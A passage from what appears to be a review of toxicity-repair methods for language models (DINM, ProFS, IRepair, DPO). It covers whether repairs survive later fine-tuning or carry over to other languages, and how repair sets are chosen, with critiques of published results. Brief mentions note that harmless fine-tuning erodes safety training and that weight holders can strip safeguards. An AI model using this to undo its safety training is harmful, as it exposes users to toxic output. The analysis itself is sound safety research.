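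Wang and colleagues also edited other layers of Mistral. The average share of safe responses was 67.9% for layer 1, 76.7% for layer 15, 77.6% for layer 31 and 96.6% for layer 32. They conclude that an edit works better the closer it is to the toxic layer. But layers 15 and 31 gave nearly the same result, although layer 15 is 17 layers from the last layer and layer 31 is right next to it. Editing the last layer may work better simply because no later layer can undo the change before the model picks a word. Editing layers 15 and 31 also barely improved on the 71.6% that the added sentences gave on their own, and editing layer 1 did worse.

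Wang and colleagues also argue that DINM partly erases toxicity, whereas DPO and fine-tuning only bypass it. As evidence, they report that DINM made the edited matrix 2.7% less similar to a toxic direction and left the activations entering it unchanged. Those activations could not change for the same text, because DINM freezes everything before the edited matrix. Their explanation for a very large change in behaviour therefore rests on the 2.7% drop in similarity, and they call it hypothetical.

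### ProFS: removing a toxic subspace

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, removed toxic directions from a model without any training. Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), uses the pairs of toxic and clean continuations that Lee and colleagues generated. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions. In each layer to be edited, the method works in three steps:

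1. Subtract the activations for each clean text from those for its toxic partner. Then remove from these differences whatever lies along the average of the clean texts. In GPT-2, that average direction mostly represents commas and words such as "the" and "and".
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the directions v₁, v₂, … along which the remaining differences are largest, and keep the first k.
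3. Remove these directions from the second feed-forward matrix W:

W(new) = (I − Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ) · W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. For example, if the only toxic direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a value vector is (2, 1), the vector extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 in the toxic direction. Subtracting 2.0 times (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no toxic part. The edited feed-forward layers can no longer add anything in that direction, but the attention layers and the unedited feed-forward layers still can.

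Uppaal and colleagues looked up the words that each direction promotes in GPT-2 medium. The first promoted swearwords, and the second promoted milder terms such as "damn" and "stupid". The third and fourth promoted words from ordinary topics, such as "disclaimer" and "nation". They removed two directions from GPT-2 and ten from each of the larger models. Removing four from GPT-2 would have taken out some of its ability to write about news and politics.

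Uppaal and colleagues then compared ProFS with DPO using different numbers of pairs. They used Detoxify to score GPT-2 medium's toxicity on the challenge prompts from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores over three random samples of pairs.

| Pairs | Toxicity after DPO | Perplexity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS | Perplexity after ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 29.7 | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 47.9 | 29.7 | 40.7 | 31.2 |
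| 50 | 47.4 | 29.8 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| 500 | 37.6 | 29.8 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 37.6 | 29.8 | 26.6 | 32.3 |

Fifty pairs were enough for most of the reduction. With fewer, the result depended heavily on which pairs were sampled, and ten pairs did slightly worse on average than five. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds on one GPU and DPO took 187.

The advantage of ProFS is that it needs so few pairs. The table doesn't show that it is better than DPO when data are plentiful. DPO barely changed perplexity, so stronger settings or more data could have removed more toxicity. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on all 24,576 pairs at a higher learning rate, the Detoxify score fell by 61% and perplexity rose by 7%. ProFS with 500 pairs lowered the score by 44% and raised perplexity by 9%.

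Uppaal and colleagues trace this advantage to how each method handles noise. The first DPO update also moves the weights along the differences between toxic and clean texts, but it includes the direction for common words and chance differences within individual pairs. DPO needs many pairs to average these out, while ProFS removes the common-word direction in its first step and most of the noise in its second. They found that far more of DPO's first update lay inside the toxic subspace than chance would produce, especially in later layers and with more pairs.

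Their test of different layers is better evidence for localisation than DINM's, because it reports both toxicity and perplexity:

| Layers edited in GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 29.7 |
| 1 to 10 | 74.6 | 38.4 |
| 5 to 15 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| 10 to 20 | 32.0 | 30.4 |
| 15 to 24 | 26.8 | 32.5 |
| All 24 | 49.8 | 46.3 |

Editing every layer badly damaged the model and removed no toxicity, and editing only the first ten made it much more toxic. Editing later layers clearly worked better. The choice between the last two groups is less obvious, because editing layers 10 to 20 left more toxicity but raised perplexity less than editing the final group.

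The first step of the method was essential. Without it, toxicity fell to 9.9, the lowest score in the study, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

### What the projection removes

ProFS also works when many of the labels are wrong. Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and clean labels on half of 500 pairs. DPO then made the model more toxic than before the repair (51.4), whereas ProFS reduced toxicity to 28.2. Swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of its difference, which stays on the same line, so step 2 finds the same directions.

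This robustness has a drawback. The method doesn't identify which side of a pair is toxic, and it removes whatever the two sides differ in most. If all the toxic texts were about football and all the clean ones about music, it might remove those subjects. Lee and colleagues' pairs often differ in subject as well as tone, so before removing any directions, a developer has to check which words they promote.

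*A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a rival method, warns that removing a subspace may also delete neutral or important information. The test scores show little sign of this. Average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 64.2% to 63.6% in Mistral 7B and rose slightly in two other models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. The largest drop on any one test was 3 points, by Mistral on a common-sense test. The edited Mistral could still explain the history of a swearword, though Uppaal and colleagues give only a few examples of this kind.

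Researchers also disagree about whether each layer has its own toxic subspace, as ProFS assumes. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) proposes a global one instead.

### IRepair: a new choice for every batch

DINM and ProFS select which layers to edit before changing any weights. Imtiaz and colleagues suspected that the best layer to repair might change during training, because fixing one layer could leave another as the main source of toxic text. Their method, IRepair, therefore repeats the selection for every batch. They took the idea from program slicing, in which a developer isolates the lines of a program that could have caused a wrong result.

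The method treats a transformer block, which is one attention layer and the feed-forward layer that follows it, as the unit of repair. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take four clean continuations from the repair set and the four toxic continuations of the same prompts.
2. Calculate the NLL of the toxic continuations and its gradient for every weight in every block.
3. Combine the gradients in each block into one number, the norm: S(block) = √( Σ (∂NLL/∂w)² ), summed over every weight w in the block.
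4. Select the block with the largest norm and freeze the others.
5. Update the selected block to lower the repair loss, 0.5 · NLL(clean continuations) + KL(ordinary text).

Suppose a model has three blocks, and the first batch of toxic text gives norms of 0.8, 1.9 and 1.4. IRepair updates the second block and leaves the other two unchanged. A later batch might give norms of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and IRepair would then update the third. Because IRepair always picks the block with the largest norm, there is no threshold to tune.

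IRepair uses the toxic text only to choose which block to train. It then trains that block on clean text, as in DAPT, so it never directly lowers the probability of a toxic continuation. One block of GPT-2 Large has about 20 million of the model's 812 million weights, but over thousands of steps IRepair can update many blocks in turn and may change most of the model. A method from 2026 narrows the edit from a block to a single token position.

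Imtiaz and colleagues compared IRepair, with and without the KL penalty, against DAPT, DAPT with the same penalty, and DPO on three base models. Each cell of the table gives toxicity on the challenge prompts before the slash and WikiText-2 perplexity after it.

| Method | GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion) | GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion) | GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 41.53 / 19.44 | 48.22 / 17.40 | 40.89 / 14.56 |
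| DAPT | 11.99 / 26.95 | 39.74 / 22.96 | 31.57 / 17.00 |
| DAPT with KL | 13.93 / 22.96 | 5.21 / 20.13 | 37.93 / 16.17 |
| DPO | 14.97 / 24.10 | 22.71 / 21.02 | 12.26 / 16.70 |
| IRepair | 7.74 / 20.93 | 10.67 / 18.16 | 5.69 / 16.56 |
| IRepair with KL | 5.11 / 22.35 | 4.68 / 18.15 | 4.94 / 16.52 |

On GPT-2 Large, both versions of IRepair left the model with lower toxicity and perplexity than the other three methods did. Averaged over the three models, IRepair with KL reduced toxicity by 88.7% and raised perplexity by 11%, compared with 61.8% and 20.3% for DPO.

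Results on the other two models were more mixed. On GPT-2 XL, DAPT with KL removed more toxicity than IRepair without KL, but had higher perplexity. On GPT-Neo, DPO had the lowest LAMBADA perplexity of any repair (26.37, compared with 26.86 for IRepair with KL).

Adding the KL penalty to IRepair did not consistently lower perplexity. On GPT-2 Large, perplexity was higher with the penalty than without it on WikiText-2 but lower on LAMBADA (30.93 versus 32.51). The version with the penalty also used a higher learning rate, so these results don't isolate the penalty's effect.

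### The computing cost

IRepair needs an extra pass through the model at every step to find the block. With the KL penalty, each step takes four passes: one over the toxic text, one over the clean text, and two over ordinary text, one through the model being repaired and one through the unrepaired model. In total, IRepair with the penalty took 2.4 to 3.4 times as many calculations as DPO. Without the penalty, it took from 0.7 times as many on GPT-Neo to 2.5 times as many on GPT-2 Large.

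In GPU time the differences were smaller and less consistent:

| GPU time in seconds | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 1,994 | 7,398 | 1,416 |
| DAPT with KL | 1,411 | 3,438 | 747 |
| DPO | 733 | 1,304 | 1,013 |
| IRepair | 2,032 | 2,010 | 545 |
| IRepair with KL | 1,933 | 2,769 | 1,193 |

IRepair without the penalty used less memory than DPO on every model, because it stores gradients for only one block during the update. On GPT-2 XL, it used about 25 gigabytes, compared with about 36 for DPO.

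IRepair was not especially data-efficient in this test. On GPT-2 Large, it trained for 8,250 steps of four examples each, or 33,000 examples in total, so it went through the repair set more than once. DPO stopped after 9,300 examples. Nobody has shown how well IRepair works with the 50 pairs that were enough for ProFS.

### Does it matter which block the method updates?

Imtiaz and colleagues tested the selection in two ways. One variant updated the block with the smallest gradient norm at each step. The other picked a single block in advance, the one with the largest average norm over 2,000 toxic examples, and updated only that block throughout. These are the results with the KL penalty, again with toxicity before the slash and perplexity after it:

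| Block updated | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest norm, chosen at each step | 5.11 / 22.35 | 4.68 / 18.15 | 4.94 / 16.52 |
| Largest average norm, fixed | 39.04 / 22.88 | 4.32 / 18.80 | 40.57 / 14.86 |
| Smallest norm, chosen at each step | 42.08 / 24.77 | 47.25 / 18.01 | 40.86 / 15.01 |

Updating the least sensitive block achieved almost nothing, but this is a weak test because a small gradient norm means that small changes to the block barely affect the probability of the toxic text. Updating a random block at each step would be a better control, since it would show whether IRepair succeeds by finding the right block or by spreading the repair over many blocks. Imtiaz and colleagues did not run this control.

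The results of repairing a fixed block differed between models. On GPT-2 Large, it raised perplexity as much as IRepair did but removed very little toxicity, which is evidence for choosing the block again at each step. On GPT-2 XL, it did as well as IRepair. On GPT-Neo, perplexity rose only from 14.56 to 14.86, so the repair had hardly changed the model, and a higher learning rate or longer training might have given a different result.

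Imtiaz and colleagues attribute the success on GPT-2 XL to the distribution of its gradients. The gradient norm of its most sensitive block was 28% above the next highest, compared with 8% in GPT-2 Large and 6.5% in GPT-Neo, so in their view repairing one block had more effect. But without the KL penalty, the same fixed-block repair of GPT-2 XL lowered toxicity only to 37.36. The gradients had the same distribution before both repairs, so it can't explain why only the repair with the penalty worked.

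### Learning rates and chance

The learning rate is a likelier explanation. The final settings were:

| Method | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| DAPT | 0.000001 |
| DPO | 0.000001 |
| DAPT with KL | 0.000005 |
| IRepair | 0.00002 |
| IRepair with KL | 0.00005 |

On GPT-2 XL, adding a KL penalty and raising the learning rate fivefold cut DAPT's toxicity from 39.74 to 5.21. The higher learning rate probably explains the drop, because a KL penalty alone should make toxicity harder to remove. With the penalty, the toxicity of the fixed-block variants fell from 37.36 to 4.32, which fits the same pattern if they used the same learning rates as IRepair. Imtiaz and colleagues also credit the better results of the KL versions to the more aggressive repair that the penalty allows.

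The lower toxicity IRepair achieved may come partly from larger steps and not only from a better choice of weights. IRepair and the methods it was compared with used the RMSProp optimiser, which scales each gradient by its recent size, so every weight it updates moves by roughly the learning rate. On GPT-2 Large, IRepair changed about one weight in 40 at each step, but moved each one about 20 times as far as DAPT did. Measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes, an IRepair step moved the model about three times as far as a DAPT step.

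The larger steps are defensible because Imtiaz and colleagues tuned each method separately, on 50 challenge prompts and a small part of the WikiText-2 test text, and tolerating a higher learning rate is an advantage. But the tuning may have struck a different balance between toxicity and perplexity for each method. DPO's perplexity increases of 15% to 24% also look high, since Lee and colleagues reported about 8% on GPT-2 medium with pairs from the same set.

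The comparison is closest to fair on GPT-2 XL, where three of the repairs ended at nearly the same toxicity. DAPT with KL reached a toxicity of 5.21 and raised perplexity by 16%, the fixed block with KL reached 4.32 and raised it by 8%, and IRepair with KL reached 4.68 and raised it by 4%. These results are good evidence that updating one block at a time can do less damage than updating all of them. They are weaker evidence for choosing the block again at each step, and they come from one model and one random seed.

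Chance may have strongly affected these results. Of the 27 repairs in the main test and the two variants, 25 ended with a toxicity either below 15 or above 36. Repairs seem to have either succeeded or largely failed before training stopped, which happened automatically once the loss on held-out text had not improved for 30 steps. If so, a different random seed could move a result from one group to the other. Li and Wang later reran IRepair and got weaker results.

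### What "error density" measures

Imtiaz and colleagues also claim that errors are concentrated in a small part of each model. The top 20% of blocks had a higher "error density" than the rest, by 121% in GPT-2 Large, 245% in GPT-2 XL and 1,138% in GPT-Neo. Their abstract gives an overall figure of 773%, but these three figures average 501%.

Error density is the average gradient norm on toxic text, the same quantity that IRepair uses to select a block. It measures how strongly small changes to the weights would affect the probability of the toxic text. A block can score highly because it matters for all text. To show that a block is especially important for toxicity, the researchers would have to calculate the same norms on the clean continuations and look for blocks where the two differ. The top 20% of blocks will also have a higher average than the rest in any model whose blocks differ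 in error density, because they are ranked and compared by the same numbers.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would train every method at several learning rates, save the model at regular intervals, and plot toxicity against perplexity for every saved version. Repeating each run with at least three random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance. The comparison should also include the random-block control, and LoRA, which limits the size of a change without localising it.

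Such a test would take little compute for models of this size. The 15 repairs in the main IRepair table took 8.3 GPU hours in total. Not counting the time to score the output, repeating them at five learning rates with three seeds each would take about 125 GPU hours, a twentieth of what Klein and Nabi estimate they used for their contrastive method.

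## 2024 to 2025: Whether a repair lasts and carries over to other languages

Most repair studies test the model only in English and right after the repair. But developers often fine-tune a model again for a new task, which can undo the repair. People also use models in many languages, and a repair that works in English may do little in Hindi.

### Harmless fine-tuning can make a model toxic again

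In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compared small open base models from Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Microsoft (Phi) with the versions the developers had trained to follow instructions. They then fine-tuned the instruction-following versions again with LoRA, in one pass over Dolly, a public set of 15,000 instructions and responses for tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Dolly contains no deliberately toxic text.

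The test used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from the same benchmark with high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. Each model generated only its most probable continuation of each prompt, and the toxicity rate is the share of continuations that a hate speech classifier scored above 0.5. These rates are much lower than the toxicity probabilities in earlier studies, partly because those studies gave each model 25 chances per prompt to produce toxic text.

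| Model | Base model | Developer's version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' training reduced toxicity in all four models that had a public base version. Fine-tuning on Dolly then raised it in five of the six models. The biggest change was in Gemma 2B, whose rate on the severe prompts rose from 1.5% to 14.6%. In Llama 2, toxicity fell slightly (by 0.5 points in the table, though the paper's text gives 0.1).

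Hawkins and colleagues fitted a t-distribution to each model's classifier scores and estimated a range of plausible values for the difference between the two centres. They called a difference credible if that range excluded zero. All the changes in the table were credible except the one Dolly caused in Llama 2. They preferred this method to a standard significance test, which can flag very small differences when there are thousands of outputs. However, fitting a t-distribution gives little weight to extreme scores, which here probably belong to the toxic continuations. The method may therefore mostly compare the models' harmless continuations, so the percentages are more direct evidence.

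Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The models may be forgetting their safety training, in which case they should drift back towards the toxicity of their base versions. Or they may be picking up habits from the new data, in which case different models trained on Dolly should end up with similar rates. The results fit the second explanation slightly better. The developers' versions had toxicity rates ranging from 0.6% to 6.3%, but after training on Dolly all six models were between 5.8% and 8.8%, and Gemma 2B was well above its base version. But the other base models also had rates close to this range, so only Gemma 2B's result clearly distinguishes between the two explanations. Repeating the experiment with a second harmless dataset would be a better test.

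### Versions that other people have trained

The same team tested 12 popular versions of these models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A version's purpose did not reliably predict its toxicity. An "uncensored" Llama 2 produced toxic text for 10.0% of prompts, up from 6.3%, but a Gemma 2 2B altered to refuse less often rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. A customer-support version of Gemma 2B went from 1.1% to 2.4%, and one version of Phi-3 mini also reached 10.0%.

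Training for another language had mixed effects. On the severe prompts, Llama 3.1's rate fell from 7.2% to 5.7% in a version tuned for German and rose to 10.2% in one tuned for Chinese. Both differences were credible on these prompts, but neither was credible over all 2,400 prompts. None of the 12 versions had published safety results, so a user would have had no warning of these changes.

### Repairs that might survive later training

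Training on harmless data also makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports this for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B after training on maths problems, sentiment classification or code. It treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier learning, and adapts existing methods for preventing it.

*DataShield* (2026) attributes this forgetting to a general increase in compliance, and reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data can still identify harmful prompts. Its method estimates how strongly each training example pushes the model towards compliance and removes the strongest ones before training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply and a small share of the weights. These explanations are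 compatible with the finding that DPO leaves toxic vectors in place and only makes them less active.

Another option is to make the repair itself harder to undo. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares ordinary models with pruned ones, from which the researchers had removed some of the weights. After one pass over Dolly, each model answered harmful requests, and a grader scored the harmfulness of its answers:

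| Model | Ordinary | Pruned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.300 | 0.036 | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.204 | 0.083 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.224 | 0.153 | 32% |

Pruning helped in all three models, but least in the largest. Three models from two families are too few to show that size caused the difference. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards on purpose, so no repair is permanent once the weights are published.

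A later repair can undo an earlier one. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) used DINM, the method that edits one layer using one example, to make ten repairs in a row to each of six models. After each repair, they tested the model on all ten harmful requests. The number of failures fell steadily only in Llama 2 7B. In Ministral 8B, the repairs interfered with one another and unsafe responses increased. Qwen 2 7B improved at first but got worse after more than eight repairs.

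### English pairs reduce toxicity in other languages

Translating a repair set into every language a model can write would be expensive. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested whether English examples are enough. They trained six models with DPO on Lee and colleagues' English pairs. They then tested the models on about 1,000 toxic prompts in each of 17 languages, generating 25 continuations per prompt and scoring them with Perspective. The table shows averages over all the languages.

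| Model | Toxicity probability before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.74 | 23.68 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.56 | 25.38 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.07 | 21.59 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.31 | 17.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.27 | 19.93 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.84 | 18.32 |

These perplexities measure how predictable the continuations were to a separate multilingual model, so they test fluency and aren't comparable with the WikiText-2 figures in other studies. They rose by 13% to 37%. Toxicity fell most in the two smallest models, probably because Li and colleagues trained all the weights in those two but used a form of LoRA for the others.

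In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The model had been trained on relatively little text in these languages and was worse at matching sentences in them with their English translations. Across languages, matching accuracy and the percentage fall in toxicity had a correlation of 0.73.

Li and colleagues think that the repair transfers because the languages share toxic neurons. Using English text, they found 36 such neurons in mGPT, some of which promoted words for the same subject, such as sex, in several languages. When the researchers lowered the activations of all 36, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. This is good evidence that the neurons affect toxicity in many languages. It doesn't show that DPO works mainly by lowering their activations, and Yang and colleagues' patching results suggest that it doesn't.

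### Clean text gives mixed results

In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four multilingual models (Aya Expanse 8B, Aya-23 8B, BLOOM 7.1B and mT5-large) on only clean text. They used LoRA with 300 neutral sentences in one of seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian or Spanish. Each sentence had a toxic version with the same meaning, which they kept for testing.

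The paper's tables give the toxicity score before training minus the score after it, so a positive number means that toxicity fell. In the row for Aya Expanse trained on English, the entry for Spanish prompts is 3.32, because toxicity fell from 27.73 to 24.41 on a scale of 0 to 100. The entry for Russian is −12.87, because toxicity rose from 22.44 to 35.31. The row's average is −1.97, so training on English made the model slightly more toxic overall. The paper's text lists an improvement of 2.34 for English, but in the table that number belongs to Arabic.

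The column labels also seem to contain a mistake. One column has the code for Amharic, which is not one of the seven languages, and there is no column for Chinese. The scores for individual language pairs are therefore uncertain, but the averages don't depend on the labels. The next table converts these averages into scores after training for Aya Expanse.

| Training language | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity, neutral prompts | Perplexity, neutral text |
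|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 10.5 | 35.0 |
| Arabic | 20.7 | 15.1 | 29.6 |
| Chinese | 31.3 | 23.7 | 32.9 |
| English | 25.0 | 21.0 | 41.1 |
| German | 13.7 | 14.7 | 24.0 |
| Hindi | 32.6 | 22.7 | 35.3 |
| Russian | 22.6 | 11.9 | 35.1 |
| Spanish | 12.6 | 11.7 | 123.0 |

Training on Spanish or German reduced toxicity most on the toxic prompts, while training on Hindi or Chinese increased it. On neutral prompts, training on any of the languages made the model more toxic, and English and Hindi roughly doubled its toxicity score.

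The model trained on Spanish had the lowest toxicity on toxic prompts but by far the highest perplexity, which rose by 60 to 123 points in every language column. On the text labelled Spanish, perplexity rose from 9.25 to 81.48. A model this poor at predicting ordinary sentences may score as less toxic only because it no longer writes coherently.

German's lower average perplexity is misleading, because perplexity rose in four of the seven columns, including those labelled German (from 17.74 to 28.93) and Hindi (from 8.76 to 25.68). The average fell because the two columns with the highest starting values, labelled Arabic and English, each dropped by about 55 points. Averages can hide greater harm to some languages than to others, as they did with dialects of English.

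Hindi was the worst training language for both Aya Expanse and BLOOM, even though it is Indo-European and Beniwal and colleagues conclude that Indo-European training languages consistently work better than others. In mT5-large, toxicity fell by 14 to 15 points whichever training language they used. Such a uniform drop looks more like a general change in the model's output than transfer between related languages. The model's average perplexity on neutral text also rose for every training language.

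They also trained models on 10%, 20% and 30% of the sentences (30 to 90 per language) and argue that this can be enough for the repair to carry over between similar languages. Most of the evidence comes from Aya-23. They found no significant improvement in Aya Expanse with these smaller sets.

### Why DPO transferred and clean text often did not

Training on English reduced Aya Expanse's toxicity by at most 3.32 points in any language, including English. The main problem was therefore that the repair hardly worked in English, rather than that it failed to carry over to other languages.

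The number of examples might explain this, since Beniwal and colleagues used 300 sentences and Li and colleagues used 24,576 pairs. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) provide a better comparison in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, because they used the same English pairs to fine-tune Aya-23, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B in two ways. DPO on the full pairs reduced toxicity in other languages in all four models. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the non-toxic half of each pair increased it, even with about 25,000 examples, and so did training on 95,000 non-toxic comments from Jigsaw.

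The toxic halves of the pairs therefore seem to matter more than the number of clean examples. Klein and Nabi's experiment with clean paraphrases also suggests this. A second reason may be that ordinary fine-tuning on clean text weakened the instruction training all four models had already received from their developers, as fine-tuning on Dolly did in the Hawkins experiments.

DPO also had side effects in other languages. Llama 3.1 became less likely to reply in the language of the prompt, and the two Aya models became less fluent. In one example, the repair removed the toxicity from Llama's continuation of a German prompt, but the continuation was no longer in German. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored toxicity only on continuations in the language of the prompt, so switching to English did not count as an improvement.

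Neplenbroek and colleagues found that toxicity usually fell more in languages with more text on the web, with moderate correlations (0.4 to 0.6) in the Llama and Gemma models but not in the Aya ones. The link with sentence similarity that Li and colleagues had found appeared only in Gemma. Similarity to English did not reliably predict the improvement either. Dutch, which is close to English, improved little in these models, although it was among the languages that improved most in mGPT. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore recommend repairing a model in each language that people will use, especially those with little training text.

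Single-example edits transferred even less well. When Dong and colleagues repaired models with DINM in English and tested them in eight other languages, only Qwen 2 7B kept much of the benefit. Even in English, many apparent successes were false. With one common setting, three of the six models responded almost entirely with repeated words, such as "Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier labels as safe.

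### What to measure after each update

A developer should keep the prompts and the unrepaired model's continuations, then rerun the test after the repair and after every later update, even if the new data look harmless. Comparing each version's results with those of the unrepaired and freshly repaired models shows how much of the improvement remains.

The developer should test the repaired model on both toxic and harmless prompts and report the results separately for each language. Besides measuring toxicity, they should count replies that are repetitive or in the wrong language. They should also compare perplexity with the unrepaired model's in the same language, not average it across languages. For a chat model, the test should also include harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, because an update can change how often the model refuses either kind.

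The test must be large enough to detect a small change. The customer-support version of Gemma 2B had a toxicity rate of 2.4%, up from 1.1%. That is about 31 extra toxic continuations in a test of 2,400 prompts, but only about one in a test of 100, which could easily be chance.

Choosing a classifier is harder, because all three studies of whether detoxification by fine-tuning carries over to other languages relied on Perspective. Once Perspective closes, a developer will need a replacement that works in each language, and speakers of that language should check a sample of its scores. If no suitable classifier exists, those speakers will have to rate the continuations themselves.

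## 2025: Choosing which examples go into the repair set

Developers who repair a model after every update, or separately for each language, will want a small repair set. But with fewer than about 50 pairs, the results of ProFS, which removes toxic directions from the weights, depended heavily on which pairs it used. Li and Wang tested whether a developer can choose good examples in advance. They halved the repair set in several ways and repaired four base models with each half.

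Imtiaz and colleagues had repaired three of the models, GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo. The fourth was Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Li and Wang repaired each model with DAPT, with DPO and with IRepair, which trains only the block most sensitive to the current batch of toxic text. They also used versions of DAPT and IRepair with a KL penalty. All the examples came from Lee and colleagues' pairs of toxic and clean text.

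### Ways to choose half the examples

Random sampling gives every example the same chance of selection. Li and Wang compared it with three published rules and one of their own.

K-Center is designed to cover the whole range of examples. An encoder turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The method starts from a random example and repeatedly adds the one that is farthest from everything it has already chosen. If five examples lay on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10 and the first choice was 0, the next two would be 10 and 6.

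GraNd calculates the gradient of the loss for each example and keeps those with the largest gradient norms, because the model can probably learn the most from them. IRepair uses the same measure to choose blocks. CCS (coverage-centric coreset selection) gives each example a difficulty score, such as its loss or gradient norm. It divides the range of scores into equal intervals and draws the same number of examples from each, so that the subset contains both easy and hard ones.

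Li and Wang's own method is Semantic-Aware Prioritized Sampling (SAPS):

1. Turn each example into an embedding with a separate pretrained encoder, so that the choice doesn't depend on the model under repair.
2. Compress the embeddings to fewer dimensions.
3. Group them into clusters of similar texts.
4. In each cluster, measure every example's distance from the centre and keep the share α that lies farthest away.

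In a cluster of four examples at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 from the centre, an α of 0.5 keeps the last two.

The idea comes from software testing, where unusual inputs often expose faults. Li and Wang call the outlying examples boundary samples and expect them to correct the model more strongly because they contain rare or ambiguous behaviour. However, the edge of a cluster is not the boundary between toxic and clean text. An example about an unusual subject may lie far from the centre even if its tone is clearly toxic or clearly clean.

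They also tested a soft version of SAPS, which forms clusters in the same way but then samples at random within each one.

Half the data meant half of what each repair method originally used, so the subsets probably differed in size between methods. SAPS doesn't use the model or the repair method to choose examples, yet on GPT-2 Large it took 1.7 seconds for DPO and 10.3 seconds for IRepair.

### Three composite scores

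Li and Wang summarise the results with three scores. The Repair Proximity Score (RPS) compares the subset's effect on toxicity with that of the full set:

RPS = (toxicity before repair − toxicity after subset) / (toxicity before repair − toxicity after full set) × 100%

A score of 100% means that the subset removed as much toxicity as the full set. The score becomes unstable when the full set achieved little. For Pythia with DAPT and a KL penalty, a random half scored 238%:

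(38.98 − 31.73) / (38.98 − 35.94) = 7.25 / 3.04 = 2.38

The random half removed 7 points of toxicity, while the full set removed only 3. With DPO, a random half removed 20 points from the same model but scored only 74%, because the score is relative to the full set, which removed 27.

The results table for GPT-2 XL also seems to contain a mistake. The RPS values for all five repair methods use 34.30 as the denominator, which is the reduction that IRepair with KL achieved on the full set. For DAPT with KL, SAPS removed 39.50 points and the full set removed 29.89, so the RPS should be 132% rather than the 115% in the table. Li and Wang report the correct value in a later test.

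The Repair Efficiency Score (RES) rewards small subsets:

RES = RPS / √α

The full set always scores 100. Half the data matches that score if it achieves 71% of the full set's effect, since √0.5 is about 0.71, and a tenth of the data matches it with 32%. A subset can therefore equal the full set on this score while leaving the model much more toxic than the full set would.

RES also does not include the time spent on selection. With DPO on GPT-2 Large, CCS had the highest RES of all the subsets (93.9), but selection and repair together took 1,851 seconds, compared with 743 seconds for repair with the full set.

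The Overall Performance Score (OPS) is the sum of toxicity, WikiText-2 perplexity and LAMBADA perplexity, so lower is better. Before repair, GPT-2 Large scored 41.93 + 20.93 + 30.91 = 93.77. DAPT on the full set lowered toxicity to 28.20 but raised the perplexities to 32.45 and 56.51, for a worse total of 117.16. Seven of the 20 full-set repairs left the model with a worse OPS than it had before repair.

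OPS gives a point of toxicity the same weight as a point of perplexity, but only because Li and Wang score toxicity from 0 to 100. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, toxicity would hardly affect the total.

### Results by repair method

The raw toxicity scores are easier to interpret. Each cell below gives toxicity after repair with the full set, a random half and the half chosen by SAPS, in that order.

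| Repair method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-Neo | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 41.9 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 39.0 |
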